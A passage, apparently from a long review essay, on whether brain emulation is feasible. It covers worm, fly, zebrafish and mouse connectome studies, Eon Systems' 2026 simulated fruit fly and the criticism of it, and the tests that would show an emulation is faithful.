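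BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that builds on OpenWorm's, closed that loop. Its 136 neurons have branches and 14 types of ion channel, and they control 96 muscles in a simulated body that zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Removing the synapses or gap junctions impaired forward movement, so the network contributes to the behaviour. However, the team checked only five representative neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others by functional group. An optimisation routine then set the synapses to reproduce the activity seen in living worms. The model therefore matches that activity closely because it was fitted to it, and its synapses may differ from the worm's.

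Simeon and colleagues (2024) left out anatomy altogether and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' later activity. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds, and each doubling of the training data divided the error by about 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, if that trend continues, extending the predictions from 20 time steps to 180, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

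Defenders of emulation therefore reply that the lack of a digital worm may reflect missing data as much as a flaw in the idea. Electrodes can record only a few of the worm's neurons at a time, and only after dissection. Light-based voltage sensors produce weak signals, and calcium imaging is slow. The reply is fair, so the lack of a digital worm does not show that emulation is impossible.

The reply also concedes that the wiring diagram alone is not enough. *Connectomes*, a September 2026 review, reports that researchers widely regard the connectome as necessary but not sufficient for understanding function. It describes a simulation built from a connectome as a twin of the wiring, "run under assumed dynamics in a single state".

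### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Researchers could not properly compare the worm's wiring with its activity until 2021, when a colour-coding method let them identify individual neurons in recordings of the whole brain. The first comparisons found no correlation between wiring and activity. But those studies covered only neurons that happened to be active, and two neurons can be active together because a third drives both.

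Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton avoided that problem by activating neurons and watching where the signals went. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, describe the experiment:

1. They engineered worms whose neurons all carried a light-sensitive protein, a calcium indicator, and coloured markers that reveal each neuron's identity.
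2. They held an awake worm still and activated one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds with a spot of light about the size of a cell.
3. They filmed the other neurons in the head for 30 seconds, then moved on to another target, for up to 40 minutes per worm.
4. They combined the results from 113 worms and tested which pairs responded reliably.

The work took seven years and nearly 10,000 stimulations, according to Medical Xpress (2023). It covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 of these pairs, about 6%, passed the strict test for a functional connection, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The signal could have travelled directly or through any number of other cells.

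The team simulated the same stimulations in a model based on the connectome to find out what anatomy predicts. They set the strength of each connection from synapse counts and inferred from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The model got some general tendencies right. Pairs for which it predicted large responses did respond more strongly on average, and directly wired neurons were more likely to influence each other than distant ones.

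Its predictions for individual pairs were poor. The standard measure of fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{measured} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{measured} - \text{average})^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The worm model scored below 0. The fit improved but remained poor when a computer chose the best strength and sign for every synapse without adding connections.

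Signals that bypass synapses explain part of the mismatch. Neurons can release neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this release. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and the anatomical model fitted them somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal present in normal worms was absent in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses.

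The clearest case is the neuron RID. Activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the anatomical model predicted would stay quiet. The shortest synaptic routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on tiny contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, and their responses weakened or disappeared in the mutants.

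Neuropeptides cannot fully explain the poor fit, because it persisted in the mutants. The 53 pairs make up only 4% of the functional connections, although Randi and colleagues regard this as a lower bound. Their model relied on assumed response times and other values that may be wrong. The engineered worms were also unhealthy and crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed. But many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse reliably failed to influence each other, and this discrepancy does not depend on any model.

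The result applies only partly to mammals. Neuropeptides reach their targets by diffusion, which may work unusually well in an animal a millimetre long. In a larger brain, the same signals might be slower, weaker or more local. But mammals also make neuropeptides and their receptors, so a modeller would need to check whether they matter before leaving them out.

### Getting the signals back from the wiring

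*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (The Transmitter, 2025) describes two later studies from Leifer's laboratory that appear to contradict each other. In one, the team compared the broad organisation of the wiring map with that of the signal map. Groups of neurons that are densely wired together mostly did not match the groups that respond together, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. The most highly connected neurons also mostly differed between the two maps.

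In the second study, Matthew Creamer and colleagues predicted the signals from the wiring after all. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* uses a noisy linear model, which in outline has the form

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,u_t + \text{noise}$$

where $x_t$ is the activity of all the neurons at time $t$ and $u_t$ is the stimulation. The entry $A_{ij}$, the effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$, can differ from zero only if the connectome has a synapse between them. The team trained the model on part of the stimulation data and tested it on the rest. It predicted responses both in wired pairs and in pairs with no synapse between them.

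A little algebra shows how the two findings fit together. After two time steps, the influence of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$ is

$$(A^2)_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}A_{kj}$$

This can be large even when $A_{ij}$ is zero, because the signal can pass through other neurons $k$. It can also be small when many routes exist, because an excitatory route can cancel an inhibitory one. A map of signals may therefore look very different from a map of the wiring.

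The 2023 failure was partly due to the model, since the same laboratory later got good predictions from the same kind of wiring data. A model with scrambled wiring did badly, as did one that could connect any neuron to any other. However, Creamer's model needed recordings from living worms to set its connection strengths. It therefore shows that wiring limits what activity is possible, but not that anyone could predict the activity from the wiring alone.

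Fitting also makes it harder to tell which route a signal took. If RID reaches another neuron through neuropeptides, a model that includes only synapses may still reproduce the response through some chain of synapses. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, told The Transmitter that the source of the causality is hidden inside the model, and suggested testing the model on well-understood parts of the sensory system. Predicting the mutants' responses without refitting would be another good test, because a model that had wrongly attributed neuropeptide signals to synapses should predict those responses incorrectly.

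Other modellers have simulated smaller circuits. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models the neurons that switch the worm between crawling forwards and backwards. Its developers stimulated the model's neurons one at a time to make a signal map comparable to that of Randi and colleagues. Without stimulation, the network settled into a state that favoured forward movement.

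Researchers often cite comparisons with scrambled wiring as evidence that the real wiring matters, but the results can depend on how they set up the rest of the model. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested this on models of fly circuits. One model learns 60 odours in sequence and is scored on the share it remembers correctly at the end. Liu compared real and altered wiring in three ways. The table gives the real wiring's advantage in score for two features of the circuit: the separation of reward and punishment signals, and the wiring from the mushroom body's main cells to its output neurons.

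| How the unmeasured properties were set | Separate reward and punishment signals | Output wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the real wiring, then reused for the altered wiring | +0.22 | +0.09 |
| Tuned separately for each wiring | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| Tuned separately, within limits from experiments | +0.22 | −0.09 |

Separate reward and punishment signals kept their advantage in every comparison, but the advantage of the output wiring reversed once Liu allowed only realistic properties. When Liu set the mix of active cell types to the value that imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Something in the model must therefore be wrong, so the reversal does not mean that the fly's wiring is bad at learning.

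### One rhythm from many circuits, and many from one

Complete recordings of activity would still leave a problem that physiologists know from crabs and lobsters. In these animals, a cluster of about 30 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the stomach muscles. Part of the ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which groups of neurons fire in a fixed order.

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They reduced it to three model cells, kept the layout fixed, and varied the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. Of more than 20 million versions, about 2% (over 400,000) produced a rhythm like the lobster's, and some of these had nearly identical output despite very different synaptic strengths.

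Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. It also occurs in single neurons, where different densities of ion channels can produce similar spikes. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) therefore looks for a population of models that could have produced a recording, instead of the single best model.

Degeneracy makes one part of emulation easier, because hundreds of thousands of settings produce a typical lobster rhythm and a modeler who wants one need not copy any particular lobster. But about 98% of the settings gave the wrong rhythm with the same layout, so the layout did not predict the output. Matching the rhythm is also weak evidence that a model has the right properties, and a model with the wrong properties may respond differently from the animal to a drug or an injury.

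Marder and Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, argued in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013) that one wiring diagram can also support many behaviours. Neuromodulators change the strength of the ganglion's synapses and how its neurons fire. A neuron may join the pyloric rhythm at one time and the slower rhythm that drives chewing at another. Randi and colleagues describe such changes as choosing from "a menu of possible latent circuits". A connectome shows all the possible circuits but not which ones are active at a given time.

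This argument does not rule out emulation, since a model can include neuromodulators, but it does mean that a static wiring diagram is not enough. Modellers also need to know which receptors each neuron has, when the animal releases each neuromodulator, and how it affects each neuron. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the worm, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that no worm simulation accounts for neuropeptides.

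### How a few recordings can settle the rest

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much of a network's activity remains undetermined when a modeller has a perfect connectome but does not know how strongly each neuron responds to its input. Even in a network of three neurons, the connectome alone does not fully determine the activity.

A stimulus of size $s$ activates neurons A and B with unknown sensitivities, or gains, $g_A$ and $g_B$. A excites a third neuron, C, through 10 synapses, and B inhibits it through 5. If every synapse has the same strength, the activities are

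$$a = g_A s, \qquad b = g_B s, \qquad c = 10a - 5b$$

An experimenter who records only C finds that $c = 2s$. Many pairs of gains fit this result.

| | $g_A$ | $g_B$ | C's response | C's response with B silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | $2s$ | $3s$ |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | $2s$ | $7s$ |

The two models share a connectome and predict the same recording, but they differ in the activity of A and B and in what happens when B falls silent. Recording A as well settles both points. If $a = 0.3s$, then $b$ must be $0.2s$, even though nobody recorded B. Without the connectome's numbers, 10 and 5, recordings of A and C would not determine B's activity.

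*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) tested this idea in much larger simulated networks. A "teacher" network stood in for the brain. A "student" network had the teacher's connectome but not the properties of its individual neurons. The researchers trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a movement circuit in the larva and the other from the adult's compass circuit.

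With recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the unrecorded ones well above chance. Without the connectome, it failed. The minimum number of recordings depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the number of neurons. Dimensionality here means how many separate signals the network's activity contains. In a simplified version, the activity of neuron $i$ is a mixture of $D$ shared signals $z_k$:

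$$x_i(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} m_{ik}\, z_k(t)$$

If the modeller knows the proportions $m_{ik}$, recording $D$ suitable neurons gives $D$ equations for $D$ unknown signals. Solving them gives the activity of every other neuron, regardless of the network's size. In practice the proportions depend on the unknown gains, so the modeller has to learn both together. The connectome narrows the range of possible proportions. The theory also identifies which neurons are most informative to record.

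This result is among the most encouraging in the field for mouse emulation, because recording every neuron in a mouse brain may never be possible. A sparse recording and a connectome from the same animal might be enough if mouse brain activity consists of relatively few signals, but the result helps much less if the number of signals keeps growing with brain size.

The student also had a large advantage in this experiment because it used the same kind of equations as the teacher. A real brain has gap junctions, neuropeptides and changing synapses, and nobody knows the right equations for all of them. Liu's failed odour model shows that a model with real wiring can still have the wrong mechanism. The method also doesn't help with a preserved brain if nobody recorded its activity during life.

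### Wiring and responses in the mouse

The best mammalian evidence comes from MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Before preserving the brain, researchers recorded neural activity in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos, which let them match the recorded cells to cells in the map. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* reports nearly 12,000 matched excitatory neurons.

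In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that connected neurons respond, on average, to similar things, both within and between layers of the cortex and between visual areas. The team used a digital twin trained on the recordings to describe what each neuron responds to. Similarity in the features that two neurons prefer predicted synapses beyond what the closeness of their branches could explain, but similarity in the part of the visual field they respond to did not. The targets of a single neuron also resembled one another more than the rule for pairs would predict.

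The study found a link between wiring and function in a mammal. It measured how similarity in neurons' responses changes the chance that they are connected, but not what share of a neuron's responses its wiring determines. Emulation requires predicting responses from synapses, and even a strong preference for connections between similar neurons can leave those predictions very uncertain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of neuron pairs have similar preferences, and that similar pairs are twice as likely to connect, at 15% against 7.5%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a connected pair is similar is

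$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.15}{\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.15 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.075} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Finding a synapse between two neurons raises the chance that they have similar preferences from a third to a half, so half of connected pairs still differ. Combining evidence from many partners would narrow the possibilities, but only if the modeller already knows what some of those partners respond to. With no recordings from a mouse brain, the modeller could use the rule to infer which neurons probably resemble each other, but not what any of them responds to.

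Modellers have used the MICrONS data to set the starting connections of artificial networks, and these networks did better than unconstrained ones on decision-making tasks. This shows that cortical wiring is a useful template for computing, but not that the artificial neurons behave like the mouse's.

### Measuring everything in one worm

Most of these studies had to combine data from different animals, and none measured every layer of one nervous system. This is a serious limitation for the worm, because up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), Edward Boyden, who develops brain-mapping tools at MIT, and Konrad Körding, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, propose to measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same worm, and to repeat this in many worms. They think the necessary tools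 now exist.

In their plan, experimenters would stimulate neurons in a living worm and record how the others respond. They would then preserve the same worm, expand it in gel and map its synapses and proteins. Modellers would use the combined data to learn how molecules give neurons their electrical properties. To test the model, they would remove an ion channel or stimulate a neuron in the simulation, then do the same to a real worm.

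An earlier version of the plan, nicknamed the Worminator Project, focused on neural activity. As Collins describes it, automated equipment would stimulate combinations of neurons in tens of thousands of worms while recording the neurons' voltages. Modellers would then fit a rule for how each neuron turns input into output. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the project's proposers expected to need thousands of hours of experiments but had published no detailed numbers or funding plan.

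If researchers measured the input and output of every neuron in a worm and combined the results into a working model, they might have a worm emulation. But it would not show that anatomy determines function, because they would have measured the function directly. Emulating a mouse or human brain depends on that assumption, and modellers can test it properly only by predicting the activity of some neurons from structure alone.

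Even that test could be too easy in the worm, because every worm has the same named neurons. A model could learn how the neuron AVA usually behaves and predict the same behavior for AVA in the next worm without using the neuron's structure. Most mammalian neurons have no such counterpart in other individuals. A stricter test would withhold all activity data for certain neuron types during training, then check whether the model can predict how those types respond from their shape, synapses and molecules.

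The best available standard for a model's accuracy is how consistently the worm itself responds to the same stimulation. If stimulating the same worm twice gives responses that correlate at 0.8, for example, no model is likely to do much better. If a model came close to this limit when predicting the responses of neurons it wasn't fitted to, and when predicting responses after an ion channel was removed, that would be strong evidence that structure determines function closely enough for emulation. The evidence would be stronger still if the same method then worked in a larval zebrafish, whose neurons spike.

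If worms gave consistent responses that the model could not predict even with complete maps of their synapses and proteins, the evidence against the assumption would be just as clear. Researchers would first have to rule out errors in the maps and equations, perhaps by having several teams try different models on the same data. If a model succeeded only when given some recordings from the same worm, the approach could still work for mice, because researchers can record part of a mouse's brain activity. It would not work for a preserved human brain whose activity nobody had recorded.

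## The 2026 fly demonstration and what would count as success

No model of a worm or a fly has passed a test that strict, but in March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a simulated fly walking over sand towards slices of banana, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. A brain made of dots flickers beside it. Millions of people saw the posts within days.

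In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading*. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon next plans to emulate a mouse's 70 million neurons within two years, or by about March 2028.

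### What Eon built

Two days after Andregg's post, the company published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes the fly as an integration of models that other groups had already published:

- the brain is the network of identical point neurons that Shiu and colleagues built from the FlyWire connectome;
- the visual system is the motion-detecting model that Lappalainen and colleagues trained;
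- the body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real one;
- the walking comes from slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, which are programs trained to imitate the steps of real flies.

Eon connected these parts in a loop. When the body touches sugar or gathers "virtual dust", the program activates the matching taste or touch neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program turns the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the controllers, which move the body for 15 milliseconds. This movement changes what the fly senses next.

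| Output neurons | What they control |
|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Steering |
| oDN1 | Forward speed |
| Antennal descending neurons | Cleaning the antennae |
| MN9 | Feeding |

Apart from MN9, these are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them. Eon's team decided by hand how strongly each chosen neuron should affect the body, and the company admits that such choices can be made "somewhat arbitrarily". In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn these signals into leg movements. Eon's fly has none of these cord neurons, so it also lacks the local loops between the cord and parts of the body, which are described in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

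Eon Systems also acknowledges that the fly inherits the limits of Shiu's model, including the lack of learning, and that its visual activity is "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The company warns against taking the result as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

Eon's account does not explain the 91% figure. It matches the share of Shiu's 2024 predictions that agreed with experiments, which came from a brain model without a body. The account reports no measurement of how closely the simulated fly's behaviour matches a real fly's.

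### The critics and the company's replies

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, called the video misleading in a statement on X. He accused Eon of trying to raise money by claiming a success that fly researchers had not yet achieved. He thinks the main thing missing is a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically, and that compiling it will take many years, possibly decades. He wants uploading to succeed and expects someone to upload a fly eventually.

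The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* focuses on the body. A body that can already walk can turn a badly timed signal into a normal step, hiding the brain model's mistakes. For example, when Minnick and colleagues ran a similar brain model with a real nerve cord attached, the steering neuron DNa02 turned the body the wrong way. That problem could not show up in Eon's fly, because its programmers had assigned DNa02 to steering and left out the cord.

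Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks after the announcement, argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if it has dust on it, feed if it tastes sugar, and otherwise walk forward. This is plausible, since NeuroMechFly's developers had already released a video of similar behaviour made without a connectome.

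The connectome may still contribute to the fly's behaviour, despite the script argument. Carboncopies goes a little too far in comparing the fly to a puppet, because the brain model does select when to turn, groom and feed. An experiment can test whether the real wiring makes better selections than scrambled wiring. Minnick and colleagues ran one on their own simulated fly, which found far fewer odour sources after they rewired it. Eon's account includes no such comparison.

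The essay suggests that nobody would have objected if Eon had announced the first closed loop between a connectome-based brain and a simulated body. But even "first" might have caused an argument, because a month earlier *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had used the fly's connectome as the controller for a simulated fly.

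Andregg replied to the criticism by telling The Verge that uploading is not "a binary concept" and comes in levels. Preserving Hope answers that, by this standard, Shiu's 2024 model would have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as would any model that includes some real anatomy. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded the critics' main point. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he agreed that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

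Eon also said in March that it was drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation or upload is, and that it would ask for comments. The code for the brain model was public by then, but The Decoder reports that Eon had not released the code that connects the model to the body. Without that code, outsiders cannot repeat the demonstration with scrambled wiring.

After the release of the male fly's brain-and-cord connectome, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains running Doom and controlling robots. In September 2026, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had yet uploaded a fly, and that a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome was still "a research-grade problem".

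### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, a study of a simulated fly that walks under the control of a worm's connectome. They had begun the project in December, before Eon's video appeared, and meant it as a warning about this whole class of models.

They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, using synapse counts and neurotransmitters to set the connections, as Shiu had done for the fly. For the body, they used a virtual fly developed at the Janelia research campus. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies had already made this body walk and fly.

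The body has 148 sensors that report the positions and speeds of its parts. A fixed random rule $P$ spreads their readings $s_t$ across the worm's 82 sensory neurons. Activity passes through the worm's wiring $W$ to its motor neurons, and an artificial network $D$ converts the motor neurons' activity $m_t$ into 42 commands $a_t$ for the fly's legs. In outline:

$$m_t = \text{worm}_W(P s_1, \dots, P s_t), \qquad a_t = D_\theta(m_t)$$

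Training adjusted only $\theta$, the internal numbers of the artificial network. It used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements and receives a reward, here for matching the recorded steps of real flies. The sphinx learned to walk with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. A worm has no legs, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm's whole nervous system, so the worm's wiring cannot be the right model of how flies walk.

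The artificial network succeeded because the legs' own sensors were feeding the worm's neurons, so the worm's signals carried enough information about what the legs were doing. The network could use that information whether or not the signals meant anything. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

Three reviewers for eLife welcomed the warning but had reservations. One noted that the team had not tested its claim about random networks, and asked for runs with a shuffled connectome, a random network and simpler systems. The same reviewer wanted the warning to cover every model with many fitted parameters, however it was trained.

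Two reviewers questioned whether the result was meaningless. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending and flies walk by rhythmic stepping, so the artificial network may have learned to use a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The team attributes the cycling of the worm's neurons to signals from the stepping legs. Cutting those signals would show whether any rhythm remained. Even if none did, the result might not extend beyond rhythmic movement. One of the reviewers suspected that a worm's connectome would be much harder to train for tasks such as navigating by sight.

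That reviewer also asked how the team would have known that a model was useless if they had put a fly's brain in it and connected the senses sensibly. The paper doesn't answer this question, which is the one that matters for Eon.

The sphinx's method differs from Eon's. The Transmitter reports that Eon also joined its parts with deep reinforcement learning, but Eon describes hand-set connections and controllers trained by imitation. The study therefore does not prove that Eon's fly would behave the same with a worm's brain. But in both models, software trained on data from real flies produces the steps, so the walking in either model is not evidence that the brain model is right.

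### Tests that a wrong model would fail

Bayes' rule shows how much a successful test should change anyone's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

A good test is one that a wrong model would probably fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain model starts with a 10% chance of being right. If a right model would walk convincingly 95% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time, seeing it walk raises that chance to only 10.5%. If a wrong model would pass only 5% of the time, the same success raises it to 68%.

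One possible test of success is whether the model predicts brain activity that the modellers did not use to fit it. Carboncopies Foundation suggests testing the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. A faithful model should show the same movement when its body turns, without having been fitted to do so. Carboncopies also wants comparisons made while the fly is doing nothing in particular, when there is no task that the body could complete in place of the brain.

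Silencing or stimulating neurons can distinguish between models that fit the same recordings equally well. Shiu's model passed many tests of this kind for feeding, but it had no body. If a model has a body, experimenters could silence a descending neuron that wasn't used to set up the interface, in both real and simulated flies, and compare how they walk. Eon's fly would be a poor subject for this test because most of its descending neurons have no direct link to the body.

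A model should also work in situations its builders did not prepare it for. Mineault reports that a demo in which a fly's brain plays the rhythm game Beat Saber was, by its creator's account, overtrained on one track and did not work on others. Carboncopies suspects that Eon's arena may allow only one correct action at any moment. Experimenters could remove that objection by presenting the fly with dusty antennae and sugar at the same time, then comparing how often real and simulated flies groom first.

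Learning is a harder test still. Experimenters can teach a fly to avoid an odour by pairing the odour with a shock, and a faithful model should learn from the same pairing at a similar rate. Eon's model cannot learn this way because its connections never change. A claim to have uploaded a particular fly would require training that fly before the scan and showing that its emulation avoids the odour.

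Each test needs to be repeated with shuffled wiring and with a simple script in place of the brain. If these controls score as well as the connectome, the result can't be attributed to the connectome.

### Forecasting a fish's brain activity

The most developed test of predicted brain activity uses the larval zebrafish whose brain Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded and then scanned. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) contains the recording of 71,721 neurons. The six-day-old fish was held with its head fixed and its tail free for about two hours while the team showed it nine kinds of moving or flashing scenes. Calcium imaging recorded activity across the brain once every 0.9 seconds.

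A competing model receives either the last 4 frames or the last 256, which is about four seconds or four minutes. It then has to predict the next 32 frames, about half a minute, for every neuron. The score is the mean absolute error at each step $h$ into the future:

$$\text{MAE}_h = \frac{1}{|T|\,N}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat{A}^{\,t}_{h,n} - A^{\,t}_{h,n}\right|$$

Here $A$ is the recorded activity of neuron $n$, $\hat{A}$ is the prediction, $N$ is the number of neurons and $T$ is the set of starting times. For eight of the nine kinds of scene, models train on 70% of the recording, and the last 20% is for the final test. Models don't train on the ninth kind, so it tests how well they predict activity in a new situation.

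The trained models are compared with two simple rules. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts its usual response to whatever the fish is seeing. In the first results, the models mostly beat both. But when predicting half a minute ahead from only four seconds of input, just 53 of 120 runs beat the second rule. The best model for short inputs worked directly on the three-dimensional video, but on the unfamiliar scene its advantage lasted only one frame.

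A model that forecasts each neuron from that neuron's own past did about as well, when given four minutes of input, as models that could combine information from all the neurons. A brain works through the connections between its neurons, so a program that ignores those connections cannot be an emulation, however accurate its forecasts. The present scores measure forecasting skill, and they will be better evidence about emulation once modellers can add this fish's connectome and check whether the real wiring improves the forecasts and shuffled wiring does not.

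The error measure is also a flawed test of emulation because it can give a silent model a lower error than a perfect copy. Suppose a neuron is active in 30% of frames, at random, and its activity is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts permanent silence has an average error of 0.30. A perfect copy, active equally often but at its own random moments, disagrees with the original in 42% of frames, so its average error is 0.42.

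Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that the measure captures little about the overall pattern of activity, and propose adding others, including the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two independent runs of the model and $y$ is the recording. The second term stops the score from penalising a model for being as variable as the brain. In the example, the perfect copy now scores 0.21, which is better than the dead neuron's 0.30. Nobody knows the lowest error that a perfect model of the fish could reach, because chance events in its synapses and unrecorded smells and sounds affect its neural activity.

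### A mouse by March 2028

Eon could assemble its fly quickly because other laboratories had spent years making the parts. Most of the equivalent parts for a mouse do not exist.

| What a mouse emulation needs | Present state |
|---|---|
| Images of the whole brain that show every synapse | Finished for a cubic millimetre, less than 1/400 of the brain |
| Correctly traced neurons | About 3,600 person-years of checking, even with the best recent software |
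| The properties of each cell and synapse | No tested way to infer them from anatomy |
| Recordings of activity | 1–2% of neurons at a time |
| Activity and wiring from the same animal | About 0.1% of neurons |
| A computer | Ready for simple neurons |
| A body | Simulated rodents exist, but nobody has a complete connectome to attach to one |
| Tests of the finished model | A public competition on mouse recordings covers under 0.1% of the neurons |

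An international team took nine years to map the cubic millimetre, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025). Science Media Centre Spain reports that the team also recorded more than 70,000 excitatory neurons in it. A project that starts with today's tools should work faster, so Wellcome's plan for a whole brain is a fairer standard. That plan would need 100 electron microscopes to finish imaging in one year and 3,600 people to finish the checking in the next. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that everyone in the world who works specifically on brain emulation would fit in one workshop room.

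Eon plans to avoid much of this by combining expansion microscopy with recordings of activity, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors. Untapped Ventures expects AI to cut the cost of checking a thousandfold, whereas Schons reports an 80-fold saving so far. The investor also writes as if all the mouse's neurons had already been mapped, which makes the remaining work look far smaller than it is.

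Schons's optimistic estimate for the connectome alone is about five years, even with cheap light microscopes and nearly automatic tracing. Hayworth expects it to take a decade or more. On either estimate, Eon would not have a complete wiring diagram by March 2028, and it would still have to work out how 70 million neurons behave when nobody can record most of them. An emulation is very unlikely to pass the tests above by then.

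An announcement by then is much easier to imagine. Researchers have already run larger networks with randomly drawn connections. If uploading comes in levels, a simulation of 70 million point neurons in a virtual mouse could count as one level. Eon can rule out counting such a simulation as an upload by publishing in advance which connectome it will use, which tests the mouse must pass and what score would count as failure. The framework it promised in March 2026 would be a natural place to do so.

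## Philosophical and methodological objections to dated forecasts

It should be clear by the end of March 2028 whether Eon has emulated a mouse. Most doubts about that project concern data, money and time, but philosophers and some neuroscientists raise objections that more data and money might not remove. For example, if there is no level of the brain below which detail stops mattering, it may be impossible to emulate a human brain by any date.

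### Whether the finer detail can be left out

Every emulation short of an atomic one assumes scale separation. Let $X_t$ be the state that a model tracks at time $t$, such as voltages and synaptic strengths, and let $m_t$ be everything finer. The brain's next state depends on both:

$$X_{t+1} = F(X_t, m_t)$$

Scale separation holds if random noise, with statistics that depend only on $X_t$, can stand in for $m_t$ without changing how the brain behaves.

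Sandberg and Bostrom argue that psychology seems to depend on things larger than individual atoms, though they leave open whether this is true of brains. They also cite an experiment that is awkward for this argument, in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision. Small disturbances can therefore grow. But a neuron is much larger than a molecule, and a model of every neuron would include the one that was stimulated.

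The best argument for a cut-off is that the brain is noisy. Molecules jostle constantly, ion channels open and close at random, and a synapse may release its transmitter after one spike but not the next. Behaviour that stays the same despite this noise, such as recognising a friend, cannot depend on the exact positions of molecules, since these differ from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom make this point in a footnote, writing that the brain's noise "does not prevent meaningful brain states from evolving".

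Averaging explains part of this. The number of molecules in a small space typically fluctuates around its average $N$ by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 molecules that is 1%, so a concentration describes them well. With 10 molecules it is 32%, and the model should draw the number at random instead. The model doesn't have to follow each molecule in either case.

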